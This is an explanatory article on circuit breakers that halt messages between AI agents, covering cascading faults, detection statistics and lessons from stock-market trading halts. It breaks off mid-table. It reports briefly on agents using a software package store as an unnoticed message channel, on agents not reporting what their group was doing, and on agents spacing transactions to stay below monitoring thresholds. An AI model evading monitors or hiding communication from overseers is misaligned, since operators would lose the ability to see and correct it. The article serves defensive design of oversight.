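# What should trip a circuit breaker between communicating AI agents

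## What a circuit breaker between AI agents is

A circuit breaker between AI agents is a mechanism outside the agents that stops the messages between them when a measured signal crosses a threshold. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts the current before an overloaded wire catches fire. Stock exchanges also use the term for rules that suspend trading after a steep fall in prices, and software engineers use it for code that stops sending requests to a failing service.

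People now apply the idea to AI because companies and laboratories run agents in groups. These agents depend on each other's output, so one agent's mistake, or an instruction an attacker planted in a document, can spread through the same channels as useful work. Stopping messages between the agents limits the damage but also interrupts any useful work under way. How often that happens depends largely on which signal trips the breaker.

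### How agents pass information to each other

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model and the software that runs it in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. What it observes becomes part of the text it uses to plan the next step. Beyond that text and what it learned in training, the model has little information to use.

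Another agent can supply that text in several ways, most directly by sending a message. The survey *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) cites AutoGPT and ChatDev, in which agents work in sequence and each passes its results to the next in a prompt. An agent can also use another agent like a search engine, sending it a prompt and getting back a response or a file. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently this way but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. Larger designs may replace one-to-one messages with a common channel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists five arrangements, including a message bus, from which agents pick up the messages relevant to them, and a shared state that all of them read and write.

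Shared memory of this kind has become more common. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early systems gave each agent its own memory and relied on messages, while later ones added shared documents and databases. These reduced duplicate work, but they also filled up with clutter, and simple versions didn't control which agents could read or change what. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in one database, where a wrong note by one agent could be read by the other 999.

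Agents can pass information without sending messages. An agent may infer something from another agent's actions or from a change in their shared environment, which *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls implicit communication. The operator may not know a channel exists, as when agents at OpenAI used a software package store as a message board by writing files into it. A breaker can cut only the channels its designers know about, which they usually record in a communication graph, a map of which agent's output reaches which other agent.

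### Why one agent's output becomes another's premise

Suppose that a company has five agents buy its supplies:

- The planner turns a request from the staff into an order with a budget.
- The researcher finds a supplier and enters its details, including its bank account number, in the order file.
- The price checker compares the quoted price with other offers.
- The approver checks the order against the budget and the company's rules.
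- The payer sends the money.

One day the researcher reads a wrong account number for the supplier, perhaps because a web page contains a typo or a fraudster has altered an invoice. The researcher copies the number into the order file and passes the order on. The price checker finds the price acceptable. The approver receives a complete order within budget and approves it, and the payer sends the money to a stranger. The wrong number passed through three handoffs, and each receiving agent did its own job correctly but did not check the number.

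Real agents behave much like this. In the smart-home tests of *Airlock* (2026), the agent that read a corrupted calendar entry accepted the false booking in every run with a planted fault, and agents downstream used it in their calculations. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) attributes some communication failures to agents sharing wrong information as if it were reliable. Software design may contribute. The framework behind *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents look for the source of a group's failure, relabels messages from other agents as human messages before showing them to the recipient, so the recipient cannot tell from the label whether a message is another agent's guess or a user's request.

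A damaged message often raises no alarm either. For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 executions of agent workflows and deliberately lost, delayed or damaged messages in many of them. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The figure was 76.2% where part of a message's content was missing. These were transmission faults, and the wrong account number is arguably harder to notice because nothing is missing from the message.

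The communication graph also affects how much harm a fault does. Under the faults that Zhou and colleagues injected, a flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks, against 3.3% for a sequential one. The flat workflow did better mainly when later agents could get the same evidence by another path. The purchasing agents form a chain with no second path, so nothing in the design would correct the number. Hidden faults also spread further in longer chains. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a measure of how far hidden failures spread averaged 0.9 in pipelines of depth three, 2.7 at depth five and 4.6 at depth seven. Engineers call it a cascade when a fault passes from agent to agent and grows as they reuse it.

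### The parts of a breaker

Four choices define a breaker. The trigger signal is the quantity it measures, and the threshold is the value at which it acts, or "trips". The scope is what it stops: one message, one link, one agent, everything downstream of the fault, or the whole system. The reset is the rule for resuming the flow.

For the purchasing agents, the trigger signal could be a mismatch between the account number in an order and the one in the company's supplier register, and the threshold could be one mismatch. The scope could be the link from the approver to the payer, for that order only. To reset the breaker, an employee could phone the supplier and confirm the number.

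The communication graph helps determine which agents a circuit breaker should stop. In a simulation with 17 agents, *Recursive Governance* (2026) follows the links downstream from one failed agent and blocks the six others whose inputs depend on it, directly or through an intermediary. Halting the whole system would have stopped all 17.

A circuit breaker can reset when a condition is met instead of after a set time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had agents place a joint food order on behalf of several users. When some of these orders failed, the researchers blocked the agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which rescued more of the failed orders than just running them again. The halt was small, and the agents could lift it themselves by reading the messages they had neglected.

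A software circuit breaker has three states, as Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains. When it is closed, requests flow, as current does through a closed electrical circuit. When recent failures exceed a threshold, the breaker opens and requests stop. After a waiting period it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through to test whether it should close or open again. *HiveMind* (2026) applies this pattern to agents' requests to a model service, with a single test request after ten seconds. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to the tools that agents use, and gradually restores full traffic to a recovered tool over several successful calls.

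The half-open test works poorly when the fault is in a message's content. For a failing service, the test checks whether the service answers a request. A test message between the purchasing agents could arrive promptly and correctly formatted but still contain the wrong account number, so a person or program has to check its content before the breaker closes.

The mechanism sits outside the agents because they may not raise the alarm themselves, even if asked to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is so far no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents tried to report or stop what the group was doing. An agent that has accepted a false premise is also poorly placed to question it.

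### How it differs from other safeguards

A filter on a model's input judges each item separately, so rejecting one message doesn't affect the next. Once a circuit breaker trips, it blocks everything within its scope, including harmless messages, until it is reset. The 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem had something closer to a filter. Martin describes a classifier that checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor that reviewed the team's actions offline.

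A rate limit caps the number of messages per minute whether or not anything is wrong, and traffic below the cap continues. An emergency switch stops everything, usually because a person has decided to use it, and has no built-in rule for restarting. Both filters and shutdowns overlap with circuit breakers. A breaker that blocks a single message is nearly the same as a filter, and one that halts the whole system is a temporary shutdown. A training method that Zou and colleagues published in 2024 is also called "circuit breakers", but it works inside a single model and does not stop traffic between agents.

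### Signals, and the errors a breaker can make

Designers have proposed four broad kinds of trigger signal, one of which is the content of a message. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a layer between agents that splits each message into claims, checks them, and blocks the message or sends it back for rewriting if a claim fails. Such a check could catch the wrong account number if it has the correct one to compare against.

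The agents' confidence is another candidate. A model can state how sure it is, and an observer can check whether several agents agree. Falling confidence might reveal a guess, but it probably wouldn't reveal the researcher's error, because the researcher copied the number accurately from its source and had no reason to doubt it.

Other designs monitor which agents influence which others, rather than the content they exchange. *CASPIAN* (2026) tracks this influence across messages, memory, tools and task execution. If a planted instruction made the researcher write directly to the payer, that would create a new link. The account number travels along the usual route, so it creates no new link.

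The last family of signals is the volume of errors and traffic, which software breakers use. It is easy to measure and doesn't require understanding the messages. But a payment to the wrong account still goes through, so it doesn't add to the error count.

Any of these signals can lead to two kinds of mistake. A false trip is a halt when nothing harmful was spreading. A missed propagation is a harmful message or error that spreads without tripping the breaker. Even a correct trip can come too late, so it also matters how long detection takes. This detection delay is the time, or the number of message rounds, between the start of the fault and the trip. In the purchasing chain, the breaker has to act by the third handoff to protect the current order, and a later trip can only protect the next one.

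Three rates describe how often faults occur and how often the breaker trips correctly or falsely. Say the company places 1,000 orders and ten contain a wrong account number. The base rate, the share of real faults among all the cases watched, is then 1%. If the breaker trips on eight of the ten, its true positive rate, the share of real faults that trip it, is 80%, and there are two missed propagations. If it also trips on 50 of the 990 healthy orders, its false positive rate, the share of healthy cases that trip it, is about 5%. Even at that rate, the company would see 50 false trips for eight correct ones.

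### The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind made a broad proposal for such breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argue that AI with general, human-level ability may first emerge from many specialised agents that trade skills and delegate tasks, rather than from one powerful system. They propose that these agents deal with each other inside a controlled market with four layers of defence: the market's design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Circuit breakers are part of the market's design.

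Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a breaker respond to general indicators of risk and volatility, and they name three specific triggers: a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, an abnormal concentration of resources in one group of agents, and the rate at which new tools appear in the network. The response is graded. A mild response raises the cost of transactions or limits the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, while the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes once the analysts have classified it and, if necessary, contained it. Elsewhere in the paper, they add that the system has to keep track of subtasks an agent has delegated, because otherwise these continue after an interruption has stopped the agent itself.

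The paper gives no threshold values for these triggers and reports no tests of them, and it says that many of its measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. It is evidence of what some well-placed researchers consider worth measuring. Whether the triggers would distinguish dangerous activity from busy but healthy activity is still unknown.

The three specific triggers all concern the amount or concentration of activity, and the purchasing example suggests where they would struggle. A single order with a wrong account number involves no unusual speed, hoarding or tool creation, so the breaker would not trip, but a rush of legitimate orders at the end of the financial year could trip it. Tomašev and colleagues address false and malicious content with other measures, such as classifiers that screen what reaches each agent.

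They also expect capable agents to adapt to a fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out their transactions to stay just below it. They propose keeping the exact trigger conditions hidden and varying them, as financial auditors do. That would make evasion harder, but honest participants could not plan around a limit they cannot see.

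## Theory: how strong a warning must be to justify a halt

The purchasing company's breaker tripped falsely 50 times and correctly eight times. It may still be worth having, because a needless halt only requires a phone call to the supplier, while a missed fault can lose the whole payment. Decision theory gives a rule for weighing these two outcomes. To apply it, a designer needs to know how likely a fault is once the breaker's signal crosses its threshold, and that probability is often much lower than one would expect from the detector's published accuracy.

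### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a fault is spreading, given the breaker's measurements. Let C be the loss from a needless halt, and let H be the harm that halting now would prevent, minus the loss from the interruption.

Tripping wastes C if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Letting the messages through costs H if there is a fault, so its expected cost is p × H. Tripping is the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

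p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the phone call costs $30 and stopping a wrong payment saves $2,000. The threshold is 30/2,030, or about 1.5%. Eight of the company's 58 trips were correct, so p after a trip is about 14% and the halt is clearly worthwhile. If a typical payment were $100, the threshold would be 23%, and the same breaker would cost more than it saved.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, whose version compares the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. They also warn against counting an outcome twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. A breaker's designer could make a similar mistake with payments to wrong account numbers.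 If, say, half of those numbers don't exist, the bank returns half of the payments. The designer can leave these harmless cases out of p or count them as zero harm in the average H, but doing both would halve the expected harm twice.

The rule assumes that the breaker must either act now or not act at all. Often it can also wait for another message, which may make p clearer. But H shrinks as the fault spreads, so a later halt saves less. Once the payer has sent the money, a halt saves nothing on that order, and no probability below 1 would justify one.

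### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Designers usually report a detector's true positive rate and false positive rate. Neither is p, which also depends on the base rate.

*CASPIAN* reached a true positive rate of 0.868 and a false positive rate of 0.05 on one agent framework. If one run in 1,000 is faulty, a million runs include 1,000 faulty ones, and a detector with these rates raises the alarm on 868 of them. It also raises the alarm on 5% of the 999,000 healthy runs, which is 49,950. Only 868 of the 50,818 alarms are real, so p is about 1.7%. That is about 58 false alarms for each real one, so by the cost rule the breaker should act on the alarm alone only if H exceeds about 58 times C.

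The same detector looks far better on a test set made up mostly of attacks. *CASPIAN*'s tests used 558 attack scenarios and 169 benign ones. With that mix and the same two rates, about 98% of the alarms would be real.

Axelsson described this problem in 2000 in software that watches computer networks for intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the cybersecurity field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. For the agents, if half the alarms are to be real at a base rate of one in 1,000, the detector can raise a false alarm on only about one healthy run in 1,150. A designer would need to see roughly 3,450 healthy runs without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, so 169 benign scenarios are far too few.

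An alarm from a detector that misses many faults can therefore justify a halt better than an alarm from one that catches most of them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a simple check that compares each tool's result with the forms that the tool can return. The check caught only 46% of the corrupted content that Dubey planted, but it flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its false positive rate below about 0.16% with 95% confidence. If one run in 1,000 contained this sort of corruption, at least a fifth of the check's alarms would be real, compared with 1.7% for the detector with the higher true positive rate. However, the check would miss more than half of the corrupted runs.

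### A second alarm, and why it may add little

One way to raise p is to wait for a second detector to agree. If the second detector has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent, both raise the alarm on about 753 of the 1,000 faulty runs and about 2,500 of the healthy ones. p rises to about 23%, so H only has to exceed 3.3 times C, but the breaker misses a quarter of the faults instead of an eighth.

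Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose that whenever the first detector raises a false alarm, the second does the same half the time, perhaps because both react to a harmless rush of orders at the end of the financial year. Most of the gain disappears:

| What has raised the alarm | Real alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | p | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 868 | 49,950 | 1.7% | 58 × C |
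| Two detectors with independent errors | 753 | 2,498 | 23% | 3.3 × C |
| Two detectors that share half their false alarms | 753 | 24,975 | 2.9% | 33 × C |

Two language models reading the same messages are unlikely to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the one third expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed. Models that graded others marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same one. A second model that checks agents' messages could miss a false statement for the same reason.

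Choosing a model from another company may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates, found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Across pairs of models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Running one model several times doesn't help much either, because averaging reduces the random part of the error but not the part that comes from the question.

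Detectors that use different kinds of evidence are more promising. On one set of agent runs, Dubey compared a language model acting as a judge with a statistical monitor of the agents' behaviour. The monitor caught every run with corrupted content. The judge caught only 18% of those, but it caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal. These results cover only missed failures, though, and both detectors could still raise false alarms on the same runs.

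### A false positive rate applies to something

A 5% false positive rate per message trips the breaker far more often than a 5% rate per run. If a detector checks each message separately and raises a false alarm on 5% of them, only 0.95^50, or about 8%, of healthy 50-message conversations will finish without a false alarm, and the breaker will trip on the other 92%. To keep false trips to 5% of these conversations, the rate per message would have to be about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent across messages. If they cluster in a few conversations, fewer conversations will trip the breaker.

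The 5% for *CASPIAN* already applies to whole runs, because each run gets one score, taken from the strongest evidence of spreading at any point in it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of undisturbed conversations with any alarm within the permitted rate.

A threshold set this way is reliable only for the system that produced the healthy runs. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one model, then moved it to agents running another model with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised the alarm on 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished them from faulty ones. It worked well again after recalibration, so a company that replaces the model behind its agents should expect to set the threshold again.

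### Adding up weak evidence

Three suspicious messages in a row are stronger evidence than one, so a breaker that trips on the first ignores the evidence that later messages would add. Statisticians call the general problem sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, their pattern changes at some unknown moment, and a detector must notice the change quickly without raising many false alarms.

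Page proposed the best-known method, the cumulative sum test, in 1954. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give its update formula as:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

Here Zₙ, the score of the nth observation, is the logarithm of how many times more likely that observation is after the change than before it. The score is positive for suspicious messages and negative for reassuring ones. The test adds up the scores and raises the alarm when the sum W reaches a threshold a. Because the sum never falls below zero, negative scores can't accumulate over a long healthy period and hide a later fault.

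Suppose a checker flags 5% of healthy messages and 40% of messages once a fault is spreading. A flag is eight times as likely during a fault, so it scores the natural logarithm of 8, which is 2.08. A message without a flag scores −0.46. The breaker trips when the running total reaches a threshold, here 6.9. If the checker flags the first, third, fourth and sixth messages, the total goes 2.08, 1.62, 3.70, 5.78, 5.32 and 7.40, and the breaker trips on the sixth message.

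Raising the threshold increases the time between false alarms much faster than it increases the detection delay. If the threshold a equals log γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ observations, and the detection delay is about log γ divided by the average score of an observation after the change. In the example, that average score is 0.56, so a threshold of 6.9 gives an average of at least 1,000 messages between false alarms and a delay of about 12 messages. Doubling the threshold to 13.8 gives an average of at least a million messages between false alarms but only doubles the delay, to about 25 messages.

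This happens because healthy messages lower the sum on average, so a false trip requires an unlucky run of flags. Each additional unit the sum must rise makes such a run rarer by a roughly constant factor. After a fault begins, the sum rises at a steady average rate, so each additional unit takes the same extra time.

With the same checker, a breaker that trips on the first flag would catch a fault after 2.5 messages on average, but it would stop 92% of healthy 50-message conversations. The cumulative sum test with a threshold of 6.9 would stop at most about 5% of them and take about 12 messages to catch the fault.

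Lorden proved in 1971 that almost no improvement on this trade-off is possible when false alarms are rare. He measured delay in the worst case, over every possible starting time and every history before it. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), Moustakides showed in 1986 that the test is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

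These proofs assume independent observations with a known pattern before and after the change. Agents' messages aren't independent, because each one builds on those before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each observation depends on the past. Designers also rarely know in advance what a faulty message will look like. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies the test to networks of agents, using as its score the measured signal minus its healthy average and a small allowance. A test of this sort needs trial runs to set its threshold, because the formula no longer guarantees the false alarm rate.

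The cumulative sum test also counts observations rather than minutes, which is useful when agents work at very different speeds, as *Bistable by Construction* (2026) explains. If the agents speed up, the test still needs the same number of messages, while a monitor whose memory fades after a fixed number of minutes may behave quite differently. A slow team may take hours to produce those messages.

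Accumulating evidence also helps in experiments with language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a model's text starts to include invented material. At the same false alarm rate, a cumulative sum test with learned scores took 11 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) to react to the cases it caught, compared with 31 for a simpler detector that scored each token separately.

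Accumulating evidence takes time, though. Dubey compared a cumulative sum monitor with one that judged each step alone. When nine or more steps remained after the fault began, the cumulative monitor's detection rate for faulty runs was 40 percentage points higher. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was 9 points. In a separate collection of recorded agent runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset, and neither monitor detected anything in runs that short. The purchasing chain has only three handoffs, so a breaker there would need one decisive piece of evidence, such as a mismatch with the supplier register.

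### How quickly a fault spreads

How long a breaker can afford to wait depends on how fast the agents pass the fault on. *From Spark to Fire* models this in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false statement by round t. In each round, every agent that i reads and that has already adopted the statement gets one chance to pass it on, which succeeds with probability β. An agent that has adopted it drops it again with probability δ, for instance because it checks a source. This gives the adoption equation:

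sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that keep the false statement, and the second covers agents that adopt it for the first time or return to it. The product, taken over every agent j whose output reaches i, is the probability that none of them passes the statement on, so 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a group of five agents that all read each other. If one agent starts with the false statement, the share affected is 0.20. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected share affected is then (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or about 0.49.

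In the second round, each of those four can receive the statement from any of the other agents. The probability that each has adopted it rises to 0.73, and the share for the whole group rises to about 0.78. After three rounds it is 0.92. These figures for spread from a single agent are extrapolations, because the researchers fitted β and δ with all five agents starting at the same level.

The cost rule can now show what a delay does. Suppose that a halt protects every agent not yet affected, that the fault would otherwise reach all of them, and that protecting one agent is worth as much as a needless halt costs. The probability needed to justify a halt then rises every round:

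| Rounds since the fault began | Share of agents affected | Agents still unaffected, on average | p needed to justify a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 49% | 2.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 78% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.4 | 73% |

A breaker gains evidence as it waits, but there is less left to save. The cumulative sum test in the earlier example needed about 12 faulty messages. If each of these five agents sends one message to the whole group per round, they need about four rounds to produce that many, and by then the fault has reached nearly all the agents. In a group this closely connected, the breaker has to act on the first or second faulty message, or it will protect only later work. A narrower halt stops less healthy work, which lowers C and makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

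The equation assumes that each attempt to pass the statement on succeeds or fails independently. But agents built on the same model may tend to accept or reject the same statements. Some false statements would then spread faster than they would at the average β, and others would hardly spread at all.

### When a small fault grows, and where the condition fails

*From Spark to Fire* also derives a condition for whether a small fault will grow. Early on, when few agents have adopted the statement, the chance that an agent adopts it is roughly β times the sum of the probabilities for the agents it reads. The adoption equation then becomes approximately:

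sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β × (sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads)

How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of the communication graph, written ρ, which is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agent reads which. Each time routes through the graph get one step longer, their number eventually multiplies by about ρ. With five agents that all read each other, every route can continue to four other agents, so ρ is 4.

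The fault grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. That factor is greater than 1, and the fault grows, when:

βρ > δ

For the five agents, βρ is 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025, and the growth factor is about 2.5. This matches the first round, in which the share rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Epidemiologists use the same condition for diseases on networks. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces the condition to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti, Wang and Faloutsos.

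The condition fails for a one-way chain like that of the purchasing agents. No agent passes anything back, so no route in a chain of five can have more than four steps, which makes ρ zero. Since δ can't be negative, βρ can't exceed it, however large β is. The condition therefore implies that a fault in a chain should never grow.

The researchers tested this graph as their "layered" arrangement, a one-way chain of five agents, and fitted β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. By the end, 92% of the agents had adopted the planted text. Starting from the first agent alone, the full adoption equation gives 93% after four rounds, close to the observed 92%, so the error comes from using ρ to summarise the graph.

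ρ describes the long run. In a chain, nothing passes the false statement back to the first agent, so once that agent drops the statement, it doesn't return there, and the rest of the chain eventually drops it too. With a δ of 0.005, the first agent would take about 138 rounds to reach even odds of having dropped it, but the payer in the purchasing chain could send money to the wrong account after only one round with the wrong number.

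The same problem affects any graph with many one-way links. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) found that the spectral radius, ρ, falls as a larger share of a network's links become one-way. A designer who relied on ρ would rate pipelines as safer than groups whose members talk back and forth. Yet Zhou and colleagues' sequential workflow completed far fewer tasks under injected faults than their flat one.

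The condition can also mislead by being met when a fault reaches few agents. With the defence in *From Spark to Fire* switched on, βρ still exceeded δ in all the reported cases, but the fault had reached only 4% to 18% of agents by the end. In the most strictly defended case, the fault grew by a factor of about 1.07 per round, so it would take about ten rounds to double. The paper describes the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

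For a chain, it is better to add up the chances that the fault reaches each agent. If the fault gets one chance to cross each link and β is 0.92, the expected number of agents affected is 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴, or about 4.3 of the five. A designer who has measured β can calculate this number before the agents start and use it to estimate H for a halt at each link.

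## Evidence from stock market trading halts

US stock exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6% in one day. They have rewritten the rules several times since, usually because a breaker tripped too easily or failed to trip in a crash. Exchanges and regulators publish their rules and study the large halts afterwards, so the record is unusually detailed. But it covers few events, and traders differ from AI agents in ways that limit how much of the evidence a designer can apply.

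### What the US rules measure

The market-wide rules depend on one number: how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* gives three thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes |
| 20% | The rest of the day |

The first two apply only until 3:25 pm, and each can trip once a day.

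The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their advisers from large trading firms, describes how a trading halt works. A computer system checks the index every second. When the index has fallen 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. Many exchanges still let traders place and cancel orders during the halt. Each stock then reopens through an auction on its main exchange, which collects the waiting orders and matches as many as it can at a single price. Other exchanges wait until the main one has reopened the stock.

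A second set of rules covers single stocks. The exchanges' "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. If a large company's average price is $25, its shares can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75 and stays there for 15 seconds, the main exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five. The rule therefore blocks individual trades outside the band first, and stops all trading in the stock only if prices stay at the edge of the band.

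The two sets of rules compare prices with different baselines. The market-wide baseline stays fixed all day, so it catches a slow decline as well as a sudden one. The single-stock baseline is a recent average, which moves with the price. A share that loses 1% every minute stays within about 3% or 4% of that average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. A breaker that compares agents' behaviour with their recent behaviour would have the same weakness, because a slow drift would shift the baseline too. One remedy is to use both kinds of baseline. In overnight trading of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date, the exchange operator caps the total move at 7%. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the operator also pauses trading for two minutes when the price moves by more than 3.5% within an hour.

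### 6 May 2010: a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and rebounded within minutes. A market-wide halt then required a fall of at least 10%, so the stock exchanges kept trading. The only notable halt was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in those 13 minutes. Standing orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, shrank to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the CME's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Afterwards the selling pressure eased, more buyers came in and the price began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51.

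The trigger depended on expected price moves as well as past ones. Many traders leave "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. According to IFM (2011), the CME's system aims to stop trading before a chain of these orders carries the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. A breaker between agents could likewise act on an estimate of what the next message would set off, such as an irreversible payment.

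The US regulators' joint report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), concludes that a pause can give traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset their parameters. A person can't learn much in a five-second pause, so most of the benefit probably came from automated traders and from the orders that built up during it.

Many individual stocks fell further than the index. About 14% of securities dropped by 10% or more from their 2:40 price, and some traded at one cent. The market-wide average hid these failures, and regulators responded by adding circuit breakers for individual stocks. Similarly, an error rate averaged over a whole group of agents could hide one badly corrupted link.

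### 24 August 2015: a missed halt and 1,278 others

Five years later, the market-wide breaker failed to trip because its input was out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of a study by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. By 9:35 am on 24 August 2015, SPY had fallen to 7.8% below its previous close and the shares it held had fallen by 8%, but the published S&P 500 had fallen only 5.2%.

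The company that calculates the index was using the latest price from each stock's main exchange. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its stocks in the index, so the rest were still counted at the previous Friday's closing price. With current prices, the index's decline would probably have crossed 7%. The company later switched to using prices from all exchanges.

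A group of agents could produce the same error if some of them stopped reporting and the breaker kept using their last healthy readings. The breaker should treat a missing reading as missing, or fall back on a second source. US exchanges have proposed using a second source for overnight trading. Their plan, which the SEC published for comment in *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), would base price bands on both the official closing price and the last sale before 7:45 pm, because either alone might be out of date.

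The single-stock breakers had the opposite problem that morning, tripping 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks, accounted for 1,058 of those halts, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund halts to a surge in trading when fewer traders were offering to buy and sell.

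The reopening rules made matters worse. NYSE Arca limited how far a fund's price could move in its reopening auction. The limits kept prices closer together, but they left many orders unmatched and slowed the funds' recovery, as The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports. A fund that reopened below what buyers would pay could then rise to the top of its price band and be halted again.

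### January 2016: China's two thresholds

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first day. It reached 5% early in the afternoon, then 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came 12 minutes after continuous trading began and the second about two minutes after the market reopened, so the exchanges were open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

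### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The current US rules had never tripped before the COVID-19 pandemic. They then tripped four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, always at the 7% threshold:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% | −12% |
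| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

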